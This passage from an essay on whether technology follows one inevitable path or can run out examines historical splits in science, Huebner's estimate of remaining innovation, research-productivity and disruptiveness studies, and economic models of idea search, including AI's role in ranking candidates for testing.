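Critics of Barnett and colleagues also argue that a few people and moments have enormous influence, and that the differences they make accumulate. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. A different officer might have passed the warning on and started a nuclear war.

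Printing is a more technological example. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, while a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. Movable type transformed Europe but had much less effect in China. On this argument, an accident of script changed which society produced the books, and later the science, that further inventions depended on.

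Determinists can read the same history as support for their view. Movable type appeared at both ends of Eurasia and flourished where conditions suited it, and digital type now handles Chinese characters easily. In the Petrov case, a nuclear war would probably have set research back or ended it, without turning it towards different discoveries. Bostrom's conjecture already exempts a world in which research effectively ceases.

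The disagreement is about whether small differences between societies grow or fade. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever people put in its way, while their critics think societies' paths keep diverging. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong recorded which technologies people had adopted in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500, and found that technological differences were surprisingly persistent. This counts against any quick return to a common path. But the study measured how much of a known set of technologies each place had adopted, so a society that lagged behind and one that had developed entirely different technologies would both have scored low. It also had to fill gaps in the record, sometimes by assuming that a technology had spread between neighbours who traded.

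### When science split in two

Politics has twice separated modern researchers who had shared the same knowledge. These separations were shorter and less complete than that of the Americas, but they are far better documented.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split that began in 1914, when the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, the Allies continued to boycott their former enemies until 1926. According to entry stamps in the Harvard library, a German chemistry journal that had taken 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

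The economists collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and used two worldwide lists of professors to identify the authors' countries. For each paper, they counted citations to work from the previous five years and compared the share that went to the other camp with the share that went to the author's own country. After 1914 the other camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, or about 85 per cent of its pre-war level. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists cited less of the newer work because they didn't know about it, not because they refused to cite the enemy.

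The subjects the two camps studied also diverged. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a method that treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same contexts. Papers' similarity to work from the other camp fell by half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to work from home. As Clancy reads the data, the gap widened every year until the war ended, then stopped growing but did not fully close.

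Researchers who had depended on the other side's best work also produced less. Before the war, American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied on leading research from home. The biochemists went on to publish about 30 per cent fewer papers a year than the biologists' record would suggest. Scientists in the biochemists' position also did less work that earned a Nobel nomination. If each camp had quickly rediscovered the other's findings, losing the journals should have reduced their output much less. The evidence is indirect, though, because a paper's title reveals its subject but not its results. Twelve years is also too short to show whether the split only delayed the same discoveries or led the camps to different ones.

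Soviet and American mathematics were separated for much longer. From the 1920s the Soviet government restricted travel, publication and letters abroad. In 1936 it accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals, and after that his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet ones. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) used the American Mathematical Society's records to see what each side had worked on by the 1980s.

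Americans published about three times as many papers overall as Soviets did. Yet Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for each American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute the pattern mainly to history. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school of probability in Moscow that drew talented students for four decades, and the United States had no equivalent. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in America, and the resulting work "was never replicated in the Soviet Union". Money and politics also mattered. Soviet research was thin in fields that needed equipment, such as computer science, and statistics could involve politically dangerous data.

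Once Americans could communicate freely with Soviet researchers, they found results they had missed. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor told him that his compatriots had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even for Soviet papers from before the collapse, the share was about 40 per cent higher than the earlier trend implied.

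The two countries did work on some of the same mathematics, and quantum theory was the third most popular field in both. Borjas and Doran did not find that the Soviet arrivals greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Clancy finds this puzzling because the low measured rates of multiple invention, taken literally, imply that complete isolation would have left most Soviet discoveries unknown in America. One explanation is that the isolation was far from complete, since Americans had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Another is that counts of papers and citations are a poor measure of what people learned. Journals have limited space and universities have limited posts, so new ideas may displace old ones without raising the totals.

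### What recurs, what varies and what would make a fork

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, concludes that policy and accident can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually. He expects wide variation because existing ideas can be combined in very many ways, researchers explore these combinations haphazardly, and whichever option gets an early lead tends to keep it. Kolmogorov's school is an example of such a lead. But Clancy also thinks that only a small share of these combinations may be useful, that people can find the same regularities in nature by many routes, and that inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution can't.

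Separated societies developed farming with different crops, and writing with different scripts on clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark. Discoveries about nature seem especially likely to recur, because nature is the same for everyone. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, as Borjas and Doran recount, and English translations of the Soviet papers were already available. Societies seem to vary much more in what they choose to study or build.

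A permanent fork would require two paths of discovery to diverge and both continue, with neither ever able to reach what the other had found. No historical case meets the last condition, because contact always ended the separation, after about 12 years for the scientists of 1914 and more than 10,000 years for the Americas, and each side could then borrow what it lacked. The evidence therefore can't rule out permanent forks, and the long separations show that differences can last for many generations.

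This matters for the no-AI path because humanity would have no other society to learn from. If human researchers overlooked a line of research that AI would have explored, they would miss its discoveries permanently unless something later led them back to it. That seems plausible for particular designs, theorems or materials, but less so for a broad capability such as cheap energy or a cure for a common disease, which people would go on wanting and could approach from many directions.

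### Late technologies have had only one run

The technologies that recurred are mostly old and took few resources to develop. A few families can experiment with seeds, and one workshop can smelt copper. Many small groups could try these things over thousands of years, and one group's failure did not stop another from succeeding. A modern chip factory, however, depends on suppliers, specialists and customers all over the world. In Henrich's model, the population needed to sustain a skill rises exponentially with its difficulty, so we can infer little from a technique that was easy for a dozen separate societies about one that needs the combined efforts of billions of people.

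There are also no independent cases of industrialisation to compare. The hemispheres came into contact before anybody had built a steam engine, and the societies that later industrialised traded, corresponded and copied one another's machines. Comparisons between isolated societies can therefore include only technologies simple enough for an isolated society to develop. They would show the same convergence whether later technology could have developed in only one way or in several.

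Barnett and colleagues offer recent examples. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Both examples suggest that rivals quickly develop a valuable technology once they can. This is good evidence about timing in a connected world, but the rivals had the same physics and computer science, and after 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. The split of 1914 is better evidence of what happens to advanced research when shared knowledge is divided. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of foreign research lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent.

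## Counts of discoveries and the productivity of research

Modern technology has developed only once, but historians, patent offices and economists have recorded its pace. If people had already found nearly everything, new discoveries should be getting rarer, and several researchers have looked for such a decline. Huebner went furthest and used such a decline to estimate how much of the technology tree remains.

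### Huebner's estimate

Huebner took his main data from one reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It lists 8,583 important events, of which he used the 7,198 since the Dark Ages. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of events in each year divided by that year's world population. This rate peaked in the nineteenth century and declined through the twentieth, despite better education and the invention of the computer.

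He considered two possible patterns. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, each invention gives people more to build on, so the rate should rise exponentially. If there is a limit and the population stays constant, the rate should follow a bell curve that peaks when people have found half of all technology and then sinks towards zero. The falling rate suggested a bell curve. Since the population has in fact grown, Huebner made the curve taller and narrower as the number of people rises:

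r = k₁ × P^k₂ × exp(−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − μ)]²)

Here r is events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, t is the year, and μ is the year when the curve would peak if the population never changed. The best fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 gave μ = 1832, k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078 and k₃ = 0.00001732. With the actual population, the curve peaks in 1873. In 2024 it drops below three events per year per billion people, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

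Multiplying r by P turns the rate back into events per year. The area under that curve over all time is the total number of events there will ever be, which Huebner took as the economic limit of technology. By 2004, 85 per cent of the area lay in the past, and he projected 90 per cent for 2018 and 95 per cent for 2038. If 7,198 events are 85 per cent of the total, about 1,300 of similar importance remain.

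In the New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), Huebner illustrated this result with a tree whose major branches are fields such as transport and energy. He felt that people had found most of the major branches and were now filling in the twigs and leaves.

### What the 85 per cent rests on

The futurist Ray Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary and the results therefore meaningless. Huebner argues that even a subjective list will do if its compilers apply the same standard to every period. They probably did not, since the book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner thinks such entries make his estimate cautious, because the recent decline would be steeper without them. But they also show that entries in the book correspond only loosely to new technologies.

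A second list gives Huebner some support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The general shape of the index is therefore probably not peculiar to one book. But Murray's survey ends in 1950, so it can't confirm the later decline, which matters most for the estimate.

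John Smart, the head of a think tank on technological change, objected that historians overlook much of modern progress. His example, reported in *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), was the car, which counts as one major innovation although a Model T and a Toyota Prius have very different machinery. Huebner replied that an event too obscure for historians to notice is probably minor. Each event may be minor, but thousands of minor improvements can add up to a major one, as they did in computer chips.

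Dividing by world population is also questionable, since most people did no research. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interprets the decline as a fall in the share of people who produce innovations. Huebner's equation implies that the number of events per year kept rising for about a century after the 1873 peak, from roughly 22 to 41, but population grew faster. Spending on education and research is a better measure of effort, but it grew even faster than population, so dividing by it would make the decline steeper.

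Huebner also cited the number of patents that US residents received per person, which had peaked in 1916. Bailey reports that this rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999, and Smart noted that it was at 95 per cent in newer data. By 2019 it was about 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 in 1916. A single bell curve can't fit that history. But patent law changed considerably over the same period, so the recovery in patents doesn't show that invention recovered.

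The most serious problem is that Huebner fitted a bell curve, which encloses a finite area and so always produces a limit, whether or not technology has one. He compared it only with a rate that rises for ever. He didn't consider that discovery might slow down without ever stopping, as it does in the idea production function when β is above 1 and the number of researchers is constant.

These two kinds of slowdown can look almost identical for decades, and would be hard to tell apart in data as noisy as Huebner's. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year and the annual number begins to fall by 1 per cent a year. If it keeps falling by 1 per cent a year, the field has 10,000 discoveries left. If the annual number instead follows 100/(1 + t/100), where t is the number of years, the total has no limit. After 20 years the field would be making 82 discoveries a year in the first case and 83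 in the second, and after 50 years it would be making 61 and 67.

Even researchers who expect a rise and fall disagree about how far along we are. Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist, told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind, which would make the explored share about 50 per cent. No one can check Huebner's projection of 90 per cent for 2018, because the only way to measure the percentage is to fit the curve again.

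Huebner's other explanation is that the human brain sets the limit. In that case, the 85 per cent measures how close people are to the end of what they can discover, which would be a ceiling case. He argued that people already receive more information than they can process, so more information would not make them more inventive. Better ways of filtering it might, and so might AI.

### Progress per researcher

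Bloom and colleagues avoided some of these problems by dividing progress by research effort instead of population. They also measured progress directly, for example by crop yields, so no historian had to choose the events. Their results, published in 2020, show the same pattern almost everywhere they looked.

| Area | Period | Research effort | Progress | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
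| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Density kept doubling about every two years | Down 18-fold |
| Major US crops | 1969–2009 | Up 6- to 24-fold | Yields kept rising by about 1.5% a year | Down 6- to 24-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Approvals per year nearly doubled | Down 5-fold |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | Up about 20-fold | Productivity growth roughly halved | Down 41-fold |

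Research productivity in new drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Progress continued in all of these areas because the number of researchers grew enough to offset much or all of the decline in productivity.

Whether this means that ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on how productivity is measured. *Should-Read*, a comment on the study from Equitable Growth, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it by about three million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one was adding over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip per year in 2014 as in 1971. Percentage growth is still the more useful measure for living standards, but it doesn't count discoveries.

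### Patents tell a different story

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to count ideas separately from growth. They matched patents to US Census Bureau records of private-sector companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. Among publicly traded companies, patents per research dollar fell over time, the pattern that had led earlier economists to conclude that ideas were running short. Across all companies, however, patents per research dollar rose.

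Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, puts the rise at about 50 per cent since 1977. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

Extra research spending also became more effective at producing patents. When a company raised its research spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by about 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent by 2016. Growth in a company's patents remained a good predictor of growth in its sales per worker, but the growth that patents did not account for declined.

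The Asterisk essay attributes the measured decline in research productivity to markets. It cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, so good inventions spread less widely. For example, if farmers don't buy an improved seed, average yields don't rise, and Bloom and colleagues would count this as a failure of research. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation in *The rising returns to R&D*. They find that each firm's research has become more effective, but so has its rivals' research, which makes the firm's inventions obsolete sooner.

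The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. In the idea production function, new ideas per researcher equal α × A^(1 − β), which rises with the level of technology, A, as long as β is below 1. If the stock of ideas had tripled since 1977, a 50 per cent rise in patents per dollar would imply a β of about 0.6. Such a rise is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy (3.4 in their 2017 draft). But it is consistent with ideas getting harder to find in the sense they use, which is that it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

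Fort and colleagues' results also count somewhat against Huebner. If only 15 per cent of technology were left, one would expect breakthroughs per dollar to fall. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent between the 1970s and the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66 per cent. This looks like older branches of technology slowing while newer ones grow. But the evidence is limited because many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues accept that those ideas might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

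The disagreement affects what AI could add. If falling returns to research are the main constraint on growth, a large supply of AI researchers could compensate for them. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this would help much less if the main constraint is something else. Growth could then stay low despite plenty of discoveries.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

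Another group of studies asks whether discoveries still change the direction of research. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) is the first version of a study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk that the journal Nature published in 2023. They used a score called the CD index, which is based on what later papers cite:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + K)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and K the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it and none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. Average scores, measured five years after publication, fell for both papers and patents. The decline was steepest in the early decades, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

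In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) objected that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets a disruptiveness score of 1 once anyone cites it. They checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. If older records have more such gaps, older papers will look more disruptive than they were. Holst and colleagues argued that excluding papers without recorded references removed the decline in disruptiveness for science, and that excluding such patents reduced it for technology.

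The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They traced much of the problem to their critics' data, a fifth of which was editorials, obituaries, books and similar items, including 456 "For Dummies" guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded there. Even without the papers that lacked references, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

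That is a strong answer to this objection, but the dispute continues. *Below the Surface* (2026) lists five studies that question the index or how researchers use it, one of them from 2026. On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), by Wu, Wu and colleagues including Park, Leahey and Funk, compiles 105 studies of the trend and reports that the large majority found a decline. Many of those studies apply similar formulas to overlapping databases, so they are far from 105 independent confirmations. But some don't use citations and rely instead on the text of patents or the similarity of car models.

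Disruptiveness probably did decline, but this is weak evidence that discoveries are running out. One study in the inventory covers 41 million papers and finds that the share that were disruptive fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so the share fell because the number of other papers grew. Wu and colleagues also include studies that found declines in Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, where artists were not using up a stock of facts about nature. Disruptiveness increased in some fields, such as surgery on unborn babies and, after 2014, AI research.

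*Below the Surface* mentions that there may be less left to find, but also attributes the decline to how scientific projects are selected. Reviewers and funding bodies may favour safe projects over new ideas. If they do, changing these institutions could reverse part of the decline without any change in what remains to be discovered.

### A finished tree or one that is harder to climb

A field where output per researcher is falling may be nearly exhausted, or it may have endless discoveries left, each taking more work than the last. In either case, total progress stays steady for a while if the number of researchers grows fast enough. The field's past record would therefore look the same whether progress was about to stop or could continue forever.

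Research productivity may be falling because of changes in who does research and how they work. The economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams, presumably because they have more to learn before they can contribute. Fort and colleagues also describe work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in which average productivity falls as research expands and draws more people from other jobs. The decline in Ekerdt and Wu's account would be temporary, and neither explanation requires nearly all technology to have been discovered already.

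Long records of a single field could help show whether it has a limit. In a field without one, research productivity might keep halving every time the technology doubles. In a field with a limit, productivity might be proportional to the share still undiscovered. It would then be 75 per cent of its starting level when researchers were a quarter of the way to the limit, 50 per cent halfway and 10 per cent at nine-tenths. Doubling the technology from the halfway point would bring productivity to zero. Productivity would therefore fall faster with each doubling, but this becomes obvious only near the limit, and we can tell how close the limit is only if we know it independently, usually from physics.

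It would also help to measure how often new fields appear and how productive they are at first. If nearly all technology had been discovered, new fields should appear less often, and each should offer fewer easy discoveries than earlier ones did. If there were no end to what could be discovered, new fields might keep starting out as productive as chips or antibiotics once were, even as every older field slowed down. Bloom and colleagues' studies of chips and crops can't distinguish these possibilities because they follow established fields. Their figures for the whole economy include new fields, but don't separate them from everything else that affects growth.

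The most informative test would keep the field the same and change the researchers. If much more capable researchers, or people with much better tools, returned to a field where progress had slowed and found little, the field would probably be close to exhausted. If they quickly found a great deal, the slowdown must have come at least partly from the earlier researchers' limits. AI now makes this test possible in some fields. A burst of discoveries would still show only that more remained than people had been finding. The new researchers might later slow down too, either because little was left to find or because they had reached their own limits.

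## Mathematical models of the ideas that remain

Records of past progress can't show how many ideas remain, so economists have made assumptions about the undiscovered ones and worked out what progress would look like if those assumptions were true. In many of their models, research is a search in which each attempt turns up an idea of random quality and people use only the best one found so far.

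*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) used a model of this kind to explain why the number of patents and the growth of productivity in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

His explanation starts from the odds of setting a record. If a thousand attempts come in random order, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all the others. In general, attempt number K has a 1/K chance of improving on all earlier attempts. Adding these chances gives about ln K + 0.58 expected improvements in K attempts, which is 7.5 in the first thousand and 14.4 in the first million. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, the total number of attempts eventually does too. The rising number of attempts each year then exactly offsets the falling chance that each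 one succeeds, and each product gets about four improvements a century.

This result holds for any distribution of the quality of ideas. The number of breakthroughs therefore depends on how much people have searched, and can't on its own be used to estimate how much is left to find. Even a field close to a firm limit would keep producing breakthroughs at the same rate, though the improvements would get smaller. This is another reason to distrust estimates like Huebner's, which use the number of discoveries to measure what remains.

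### Three kinds of tail

How much remains depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning the chances of ideas far better than the usual ones.

Suppose first that the tail is bounded, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 10. The best of K attempts is then typically about 10 × (1 − 1/K), which is 9.99 after a thousand attempts and 9.99999 after a million, so nearly all the progress comes early. The limit of 10 would apply to AI as much as to people, so this is not a ceiling case.

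In an exponential tail, the chance that an idea exceeds quality x is e^(−x), and the best of K attempts has a quality of about ln K. That is 6.9 after a thousand attempts, 13.8 after a million and 20.7 after a billion. Quality has no upper limit, but each further 6.9 units requires a thousand times as many total attempts. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has an even thinner tail. Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that, for a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, improving on the current best takes an average of two attempts if its quality is 0, six if it is 1 and over three million if it is 5.

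A Pareto tail is much thicker. The chance that an idea exceeds quality x is x^(−β), and the best of K attempts grows roughly as K^(1/β). With β at 3, the best idea has a quality of about 10 after a thousand attempts, 100 after a million and 1,000 after a billion. Whatever the current best, one improvement in eight at least doubles it. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the model, proves that only the Pareto distribution makes the typical percentage improvement independent of how far technology has come. Kortum needed that property because without it a constant number of patents can't produce constant percentage growth.

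The Pareto case also leads back to the idea production function. If technology A equals K^(1/β), it grows at 1/β times the growth rate of K. If researchers make S attempts a year, K grows at the rate S/K, which equals S × A^(−β). So

growth rate of A = (1/β) × S × A^(−β)

Bloom and colleagues used this equation, with α equal to 1/β. Their β estimate of 3.1 for the American economy would describe the shape of the tail from which people have been drawing ideas. With an exponential or bounded tail, the measured β would keep rising as technology advanced. A steady rise in β over a long period would therefore suggest a tail thinner than Pareto, though other changes in how people do research could also make β rise.

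With a constant number of researchers, growth under this equation slows but never stops. In Kortum's model it can stop, because patents become more valuable only as the economy's population or skills grow. If neither grows, research eventually stops being worthwhile, and productivity stops rising even though better ideas remain to be found.

### Ideas made from other ideas

Kortum assumed for simplicity that the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, so in his model earlier discoveries don't make later ones easier. He suggested that new general knowledge might shift the distribution upwards. In a technology tree, each discovery helps in a more specific way, by becoming a component that people can use to make other discoveries.

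Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model on that idea. In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce new ones. Clancy illustrates the model with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 different pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas. They then have 149 ideas and 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth is unremarkable for a few rounds, but researchers have about 1.6 million new pairs to test in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

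Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine or modify the goods they have, more or less at random, and occasionally produce something useful. This process is certain to lead to a sudden takeoff after a very long period of slow change. If this is right, industrialisation was bound to happen somewhere eventually, which favours the view that the major stages of technology don't depend on accident. But history contains only one takeoff, and many other models of accelerating change would also fit it.

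Modern growth hasn't exploded in this way, and Weitzman's model includes a reason. Combining ideas takes effort, and there are soon more combinations than anybody can try. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The whole output of the American economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would then have paid for 21 million tests. That is more than enough to test every combination in the fifth round of the example, but far too few for the sixth. From then on, the pace of progress depends only on the resources available for testing. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form.

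This conclusion doesn't guarantee that growth continues. Clancy points out that steady growth in the model requires the share of combinations that are useful to stay constant. Growth can stop if ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, but the same equations can produce infinite growth if ideas get easier to combine, perhaps because people invent AI to help.

### From N ingredients to 2^N recipes

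In Weitzman's model an idea is either useful or useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones instead let combinations vary in quality, as Kortum had, and asked what happens when the number of attempts grows as fast as the number of combinations.

Jones treats technologies as ingredients and ideas as recipes. Each recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, so flour, eggs and milk give eight recipes: one with all three, three with two, three with one, and one with none. A fourth ingredient doubles the total, because each of the eight recipes can include it or leave it out. In general, N ingredients give 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million, and 266 give about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

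Now suppose that the recipes' qualities have an exponential tail. The best of K recipes has a quality of about ln K, and if K is 2^N, then

ln K = N × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × N

Each new ingredient adds about 0.69 units to the quality of the best recipe, which is about 69 with 100 ingredients and about 139 with 200. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. With an exponential tail, better recipes become exponentially harder to find, but the number of possible recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, which compensates. Jones thus showed that steady growth does not require a Pareto tail.

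It does require the distribution's tail and the number of attempts to match. The table shows how a few distributions behave. In the first column, people test recipes one at a time, and the total number tested grows by a steady percentage a year. In the second, the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage a year, and people evaluate every recipe.

| Upper tail | Attempts grow steadily | Ingredients grow steadily |
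|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Progress creeps towards the limit | Progress gets close to the limit sooner |
| Gompertz, thinner than exponential | Each gain takes far longer than the last | Equal gains each year, so percentage growth fades |
| Exponential | Equal gains each year, so percentage growth fades | Steady percentage growth |
| Lognormal, thicker than exponential | Percentage growth fades slowly | Growth keeps accelerating |
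| Pareto | Steady percentage growth | Explosive growth |

Jones also assumes that the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers grows. If the number of researchers stayed constant and each added the same number of ingredients a year, the best recipe would improve by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth would fall.

### Who tests the recipes?

The second column of the table requires somebody to evaluate all 2^N recipes, which looks impossible well before N reaches 266. Jones replies that most recipes need hardly any evaluation. When Paul Romer presented calculations of the number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without making it. Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves without examining most possible lines, and the mathematician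 Henri Poincaré wrote that sterile combinations never entered an inventor's mind. In Jones's simplest version, the number of recipes per researcher that beat the current best is constant, so nobody has to spend time on more than a few.

The reply holds only if people can identify those few recipes for free. If rejecting each recipe costs money, the number of tests can grow only as fast as research budgets, and the first column applies again. With an exponential tail, percentage growth then falls towards zero.

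Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, modelled researchers who get worse at sorting through combinations of components as the combinations multiply. According to Clancy, technological progress in their model slows but never stops. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that AI could remove the problem for good, because with enough components even a superintelligence could no longer search the combinations efficiently. Clancy adds that the American patent office divides technology into over 150,000 detailed categories, which could be combined in more than 10^45,000 ways.

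That number is less decisive than it looks. Engineers design a bridge by calculating which designs will stand up, not by considering subsets of the patent classification, and one law of mechanics rules out countless designs at once. The searcher's ability to predict quality before testing matters more, and this is also where AI could make the most difference.

### AI that ranks the candidates

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes innovation as prediction followed by testing. Its example is a search for a small molecule that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model, which may be a chemist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the most promising candidate first and continues down the list until one works, or until the next candidate's chance of success is too low to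 justify the cost of a test.

Suppose that a success is worth 100 times the cost of a test, so that candidates with at least a 1 per cent chance are worth testing. A weak model picks out 50 candidates with a 1 per cent chance each. The search then has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding and takes about 39 tests on average. A better model picks out five candidates with a 10 per cent chance each and rules out the others as not worth testing. The chance of success is now 41 per cent, and the average search takes about four tests.

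Better prediction affects timing, as in this example, but not depth, because it doesn't create better molecules. It can also affect reach. In many older models of invention, every test has the same chance of success, so anyone who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. In this model, a search can fail even though a working molecule exists. If chemists give that molecule a 0.1 per cent chance, they never test it, whereas an AI system that gives it a 10 per cent chance puts it at the top of the list. Without AI, the molecule would go undiscovered, at least until tests became cheaper, the drug became more valuable or chemists learned to predict better.

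Better prediction can increase a laboratory's discoveries only until every test succeeds. A laboratory that runs 100 tests a year and succeeds with one of them would make ten discoveries a year if its success rate rose to 10 per cent, and 100 if its predictions were perfect. To gain more after that, it would have to run more tests or use AI to choose candidates that are worth more when they succeed. A laboratory that already succeeds a tenth of the time can increase its discoveries at most tenfold through better prediction. Agrawal and colleagues therefore treat prediction and testing as complements, and warn that much of AI's potential benefit may not arrive without a large investment in testing.

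The speed of tests matters as well as their number. When a test takes years, as in drug trials, a company may have to choose a batch of candidates in advance and test them side by side, paying for every test even if the first candidate would have been enough. Fast tests let researchers test candidates one at a time, use each result to improve the next prediction and stop at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues argue that science can get stuck running slow tests in parallel, because better prediction, faster equipment and reorganised laboratories help most when they arrive together. "Self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses an experiment, robots perform it and the result goes back to the AI, are an attempt to make all three changes at once.

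Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the argument to four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages, so one very unproductive stage can keep overall productivity low. They also assume that tasks requiring judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, so AI that did all four stages well would require a different model. Testing would still take time where it involved growing cells or treating patients, but a mathematical idea is tested by proof, which needs no laboratory.

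### Which model fits the evidence

Kortum's and Jones's models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, improvements are large, and a constant number of them each year can sustain steady growth. Consistent with this, American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model, which has a thin tail, improvements are small, so steady growth requires more and more of them. By 2019 the annual number of patents had reached 186,000 for American inventors and 390,000 including foreign ones. Breakthrough patents also increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones notes that under Kortum's model the increase in patents would have raised economic growth eightfold, which did not happen.

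Changes in patent law may account for part of the increase, as Jones acknowledges. But patenting also rose in 121 of 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. This is reasonable evidence that improvements have been getting smaller. It doesn't show that improvements will continue for ever, since a bounded distribution combined with a growing cookbook would also produce more and more patents, each worth less. Fort and colleagues found rising patents alongside weak productivity growth, which would fit a limit as well as it fits their own explanations.

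Other evidence counts against Jones's model. With a thin tail, the best idea in each line of business is eventually close in quality to the second best, so companies' profit margins and the differences in productivity between them should shrink over time. Jones concedes that his model therefore needs a separate explanation of why companies differ so much, whereas Kortum's includes one.

The supply of ingredients is also uncertain. Youn, Strumsky and Bettencourt found that inventors keep producing new combinations of technologies, but the creation of new building blocks has slowed significantly. This doesn't directly contradict Jones, because he counts the ingredients whose recipes people have evaluated, and there may be a large backlog of others. But if new building blocks stay scarce, steady growth in ingredients can't last indefinitely.

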